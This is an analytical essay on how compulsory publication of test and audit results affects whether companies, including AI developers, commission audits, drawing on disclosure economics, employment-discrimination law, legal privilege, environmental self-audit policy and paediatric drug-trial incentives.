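In *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985), the economists Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed a seller that doesn't yet know how good its product is. As Escudé (2023) describes the model in *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, the seller can either run a test that fully reveals and proves the quality or learn nothing. The test is free, as Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) note in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, and buyers can't see whether the seller has run it.

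Suppose the product is equally likely to be worth $20, $60 or $100, and buyers pay what they expect it to be worth. If the seller may keep quiet, the argument runs as follows:

1. If buyers thought that a silent seller hadn't tested, they would pay the average, $60.
2. The seller would then do better to test in secret, reveal a $100 result and hide anything lower. This would bring it about $73 on average.
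3. Buyers can work this out, so they assume that a silent seller has tested and disliked the result. Unravelling then brings their offer to a silent seller down to $20.
4. A seller that really hasn't tested can't prove it and would also get $20, so it tests and publishes.

Now suppose the law requires the seller to reveal any result it has. Buyers can take silence to mean that the seller hasn't tested, so they pay $60. A seller that tests will get $20, $60 or $100, which is also $60 on average. It gains nothing by testing, so any cost or dislike of risk will deter it. *How to Sell Hard Information* (2020) summarises Matthews and Postlewaite's result that the seller tests and reveals everything if disclosure is voluntary, but doesn't test if it is compulsory.

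The first half of this result holds only if buyers are suspicious of sellers who disclose nothing, and many of the people in Jin and colleagues' experiment weren't suspicious enough. If buyers kept paying these sellers $60, sellers would still run plenty of tests but would hide the bad results, which would make the public record misleading.

### When tests cost money

In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model firms whose testing costs differ. Each firm starts out knowing no more than its customers about how much harm its product does, and customers can't see whether it has paid for a test. Some firms test even if they must disclose the result, because good news raises profit by more than bad news lowers it. This is because a firm with good news can both charge more and sell more.

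A made-up example shows how much the rule can matter. A product costs nothing to make and is equally likely to do no harm or $4 of harm per unit. At a price of *p* dollars, the firm sells 10 − *p* − *h* million units, where *h* is the harm per unit that customers expect, so its maximum profit is ((10 − *h*)/2)² million dollars. If half of all firms test when they are free to withhold the results, customers will expect about $2.67 of harm per unit from a silent firm.

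| Firm's profit, before the cost of the test | Must disclose | May keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds no harm | $25 million | $25 million |
| Tests and finds $4 of harm | $9 million | $13.4 million |
| Average if it tests | $17 million | $19.2 million |
| Doesn't test | $16 million | $13.4 million |
| Gain from testing | $1 million | $5.8 million |

A firm that must disclose the result will pay up to $1 million for the test, while one that may withhold it will pay up to $5.8 million. Part of the difference comes from being able to hide bad news. The rest arises because customers can't tell an untested firm from one hiding a bad result, so they pay both less.

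The extra tests may not be worth their cost. If everyone learned the result and the product sold at cost, the information in this example would be worth $2 million to society. Under a duty to disclose, no firm will buy a test for $1.5 million, so too few tests are done. But firms allowed to keep quiet will spend $5 million on a test worth at most $2 million to society, and hide half the results. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society.

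An earlier model was more favorable to compulsory disclosure. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers who are allowed to withhold information have too strong an incentive to investigate, and that requiring them to disclose is desirable. According to Bar-Gill and Porat, this result depends on the seller and buyer being equally well informed at the start.

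AI developers usually know more about their systems than customers do, even before an audit. Bar-Gill and Porat illustrate why this matters with a homeowner who suspects that there is water under her house. If she must disclose what a surveyor finds, she may not hire one, so that buyers assume her house is average. The duty to disclose thus discourages the inspections that matter most, while owners of drier houses may pay for needless surveys to set themselves apart.

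Compulsory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure in the basic model, because a buyer won't repair a fault that the seller has hidden. Voluntary disclosure can do better if the seller can make improvements before the sale. This exception matters for AI because a developer is often the only party able to repair its AI model.

### Easier tests and visible tests

A company can also choose an audit that is easy to pass. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models sellers who choose their own test and can hide the result by claiming to have none. In the model, sellers choose simple pass-or-fail tests that are too easy to pass. Easy tests are therefore a problem even without a duty to publish, and a minimum standard for tests would help whether or not publication is compulsory.

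Publication can make a rigorous test less attractive. *Information Validates the Prior* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2020) shows that fewer sellers take a public test as it becomes more informative. Suppose a vendor privately rates its software at 60 out of 100, while buyers assume that software sent for testing averages 80. A perfect test would lower the buyers' rating to 60, while a vague one might lower it only to 75. If buyers rate untested software at 50 and a test costs the equivalent of 15 points, the vendor will take the vague test and refuse the perfect one.

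Models of hidden testing also suggest that an audit registry could lead companies to audit less, because it would let an AI company prove that it had never had an audit. When buyers can't see who has tested, they are suspicious of a seller that discloses nothing, which puts pressure on sellers to test. DeMarzo and colleagues find that if buyers could always see which test a seller had taken, the seller would expect the same price whatever it chose, and so would avoid any test that cost money. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) similarly finds that a seller would like to promise not to test, but can't resist testing when it is hidden and cheap, which benefits the buyer.

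This drawback is probably small at present, because few AI companies face much suspicion for lacking an audit. In the earlier example, where one vendor in five commissioned an audit, a registry would raise readers' estimate for an unaudited vendor only from 0.47 to 0.50. A registry would therefore remove little of the pressure to commission an audit, though it would remove more in an industry where nearly every company had one.

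### A bias audit as evidence

US employment law gives employers a strong reason to avoid a public record of bias. A rejected applicant can challenge a particular practice, such as using a hiring tool, by showing that it selects one group much less often than another, without proving that the employer meant to discriminate. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.

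Applicants usually have to sue to get the figures they need for the first step of a discrimination case, but a published bias audit may give them those figures free. *Null Compliance* notes that the federal regulator would also normally need a complaint to see the figures, and that no federal body had offered employers protection for audits done under a local law. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give this type of case low priority, but applicants can still sue.

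Some employers avoided audits when New York City's hiring law took effect. In September 2023, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that several clients of one auditor had set their audits aside after the final rules clarified which uses of a tool the law covered. The clients said the law didn't cover them because people had enough say in their hiring decisions. A lawyer had heard employers discuss giving up AI tools for New York jobs, but he didn't know whether any had. Another lawyer said that litigators and competitors could collect the published figures.

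These accounts come from a few professionals, and the clarification removed the duty to audit along with the duty to publish. We can't tell how many of these employers would have audited privately.

Publication can also worry an employer with nothing to hide, because small samples produce alarming numbers by chance. The insurer The Hartford published audits for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications. For groups of fewer than ten people, the impact ratios ranged from 0.33 to 0.79, and the audit included a warning that such ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". Morgan Stanley's audit covered 263,064 applications and had no ratio below 0.9. Reports could show the margin of error beside each ratio, but journalists might still leave it out of a headline.

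### Audits behind a lawyer

US companies can generally keep their communications with lawyers private if the purpose is to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this attorney-client privilege to what employees told a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. Courts have also extended it to some experts whom lawyers hire to help them understand the facts.

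A company that wants to keep an AI audit private can have its law firm hire the auditor. The auditor reports to the lawyers, who use the findings to advise the company on its legal risks. If the findings are favorable, the company can waive legal privilege and publish them, or order a second audit for the public. Otherwise, it can fix the system in private or do nothing.

The privilege protects the communications but not the facts behind them. Applicants who sue can still demand the hiring records and ask their own expert to calculate the ratios. Hiring the auditor through a law firm doesn't always keep the report confidential. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers engage the security firm Mandiant, then claimed that Mandiant's report was covered by a related protection for documents prepared for a lawsuit. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to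 the customers suing it, because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. By the same reasoning, a company would struggle to use that protection for an audit that the law requires.

Lawyers may respond to compulsory publication by advising companies to put less in writing. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing full reports or recommending improvements. An AI company that took such advice could protect itself in court but learn less about its own system.

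### What happened with environmental audits

Factories have faced a similar choice for decades, because a factory that looks for illegal pollution may create evidence against itself. Oregon passed a law in 1993 to protect companies' environmental self-audits, and by the end of the decade about half of the US states had similar laws. Some made audit reports privileged, which limited their use in court, some gave companies immunity from certain penalties if they reported and fixed violations they had found themselves, and many did both.

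The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws and offered lower fines instead. Under its 1995 audit policy, revised in 2000, a company that meets nine conditions avoids the part of a fine based on the seriousness of the violation, though it may still have to pay back whatever it gained by breaking the rules. The conditions include finding the violation through a systematic audit or similar process, reporting it within 21 days and normally correcting it within 60. If a company meets every condition except systematic discovery, the EPA cuts the part based on seriousness by 75%.

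The evidence that companies need secrecy before they will audit is weak. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, which the EPA cited when it announced the policy, more than 90% of the companies that audited said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. Among larger companies that didn't audit, worries about confidentiality ranked near the bottom of their reasons. Companies may not describe their motives accurately, but a 1998 study for the National Conference of State Legislatures compared factories in states with and without the protective laws and found no sign that the laws had increased auditing.

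Protection from penalties seems to have more effect on what companies report. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the EPA's policy if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity for the violations they disclosed. The study measured disclosures, so it can't show whether facilities also did more audits.

Companies may also disclose only minor violations. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the EPA's audit policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor and more often involved faulty paperwork than pollution.

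The evidence is mixed on whether self-auditing improves compliance. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that facilities that disclosed violations later improved their compliance and environmental performance. But Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on compliance among manufacturers in Michigan. In both studies, companies chose whether to audit or disclose, so those that did may already have differed from the rest.

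Environmental audits are an imperfect guide to AI. The companies mostly inspected themselves and reported to a regulator, while a published AI audit also reaches customers and competitors. Inspectors could find many of the same violations without the company's help, so a company gained less by not looking for them. An AI company that faces no inspections has more to gain from not looking for problems.

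### Why drug companies keep running trials

A duty to publish makes a failed drug trial more embarrassing, but a drug company can't respond by refusing to test, because US law requires good evidence from controlled trials before it can sell a new drug. Most AI companies can sell a system without an outside audit, so they could avoid the embarrassment by not commissioning one.

Companies have less reason to test a drug once it is on sale. Levin, Peck and Ye (2009) note that a company sometimes learns that an approved drug works for a different condition, but can't advertise this without costly trials. Doctors may already be prescribing the drug for that condition, so the company might prefer keeping those sales to risking a failed trial.

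Drug trials in children posed this problem for years, and Congress used both a reward and a requirement to solve it. From 1997, a company that carried out the paediatric studies regulators had requested could get six more months of protection from competitors, whether or not the drug worked. A 2003 law then let regulators require many such studies. A reward that doesn't depend on the result could also suit AI audits. For example, governments could give some preference in purchasing to any company that published a thorough audit and fixed what it found.

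### Rules that keep companies testing

The most direct answer is to require the audit as well as its publication, as Illinois will from 2028. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if a government could perfectly control testing, it should also make firms disclose the results. But regulators seldom know enough to choose all the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell cite US rules that required bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test for fire but not toxic smoke. A compulsory audit of the health chatbot might cover heart attacks but not strokes. The company would then have little reason to commission a wider audit, because it would have to publish that too.

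Exempting early internal tests lets developers look for faults without creating a public record each time. But it also lets a company practise in private, as leaving these tests out of a registry does. The exemption should therefore end when the public starts using the tested version. Otherwise a developer could find a dangerous fault in a product already on sale and keep it private by calling the work an internal test. Regulators could require confidential reports of serious faults found before release, though this would discourage some early testing.

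If the company had time to fix a fault before publication, it could announce the problem and the repair together. Suppose the chatbot's auditor delivers its report on 1 June and the company gets 60 days. By 31 July the public would see the original result, the repair and the result of a new test, whether or not the repair had worked. Bar-Gill and Porat found that a similar delay, in which sellers must disclose only after the sale, gives them more reason to investigate than immediate disclosure does, but less than a right to stay silent.

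This delay leaves people who use the chatbot in June and July exposed to the fault. If a fault could kill someone, the company should warn users immediately or withdraw the feature, even if the full report comes later. The company might also fix only the cases that the auditor tried, so the new test should use different ones.

Companies have less reason to avoid audits if they face lower penalties for faults that they find and disclose. Under a Texas AI law in force since January 2026, a company can escape liability for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including red-teaming. But a company has less reason to prevent faults if finding them removes the whole penalty. The EPA's approach is better on this point because the agency can still make a company give up what it gained from the violation. Neither approach protects a company from losing customers, which may be what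 it fears most.

Legislators could instead limit how people use a published audit in court. The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its reports on plane crashes, but people suing for damages can't use those reports as evidence. Airlines and manufacturers can still learn from them, and victims have to prove their case from the underlying facts. Proving a case that way would be harder for someone harmed by a chatbot, because the company holds most of the facts and experts are expensive. A narrower rule could keep the auditor's conclusions out of court but give the injured person access to the test data.

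Protection can also depend on what the company does after the audit. A US lender that tests itself for discrimination can keep some results out of court if it corrects any likely violations, but it loses this protection if it voluntarily makes the results public. An AI law could reverse the last condition and protect only companies that publish. Massachusetts gives employers a defence against certain claims of unequal pay if they have reviewed their pay in good faith within three years and made reasonable progress on any gaps. Workers who were underpaid before the employer closed the gap bear the loss from such a defence.

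Another approach is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was and whether or not it tested. Not knowing about a fault therefore doesn't save it any money. Polinsky and Shavell show that compulsory disclosure then makes no difference in their model, because customers know they will get full compensation. Strict liability works less well if victims can't trace their injury to the product or no payment can make up for it. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision, and the family of a patient who died because software missed a stroke would rather have known about the fault beforehand.
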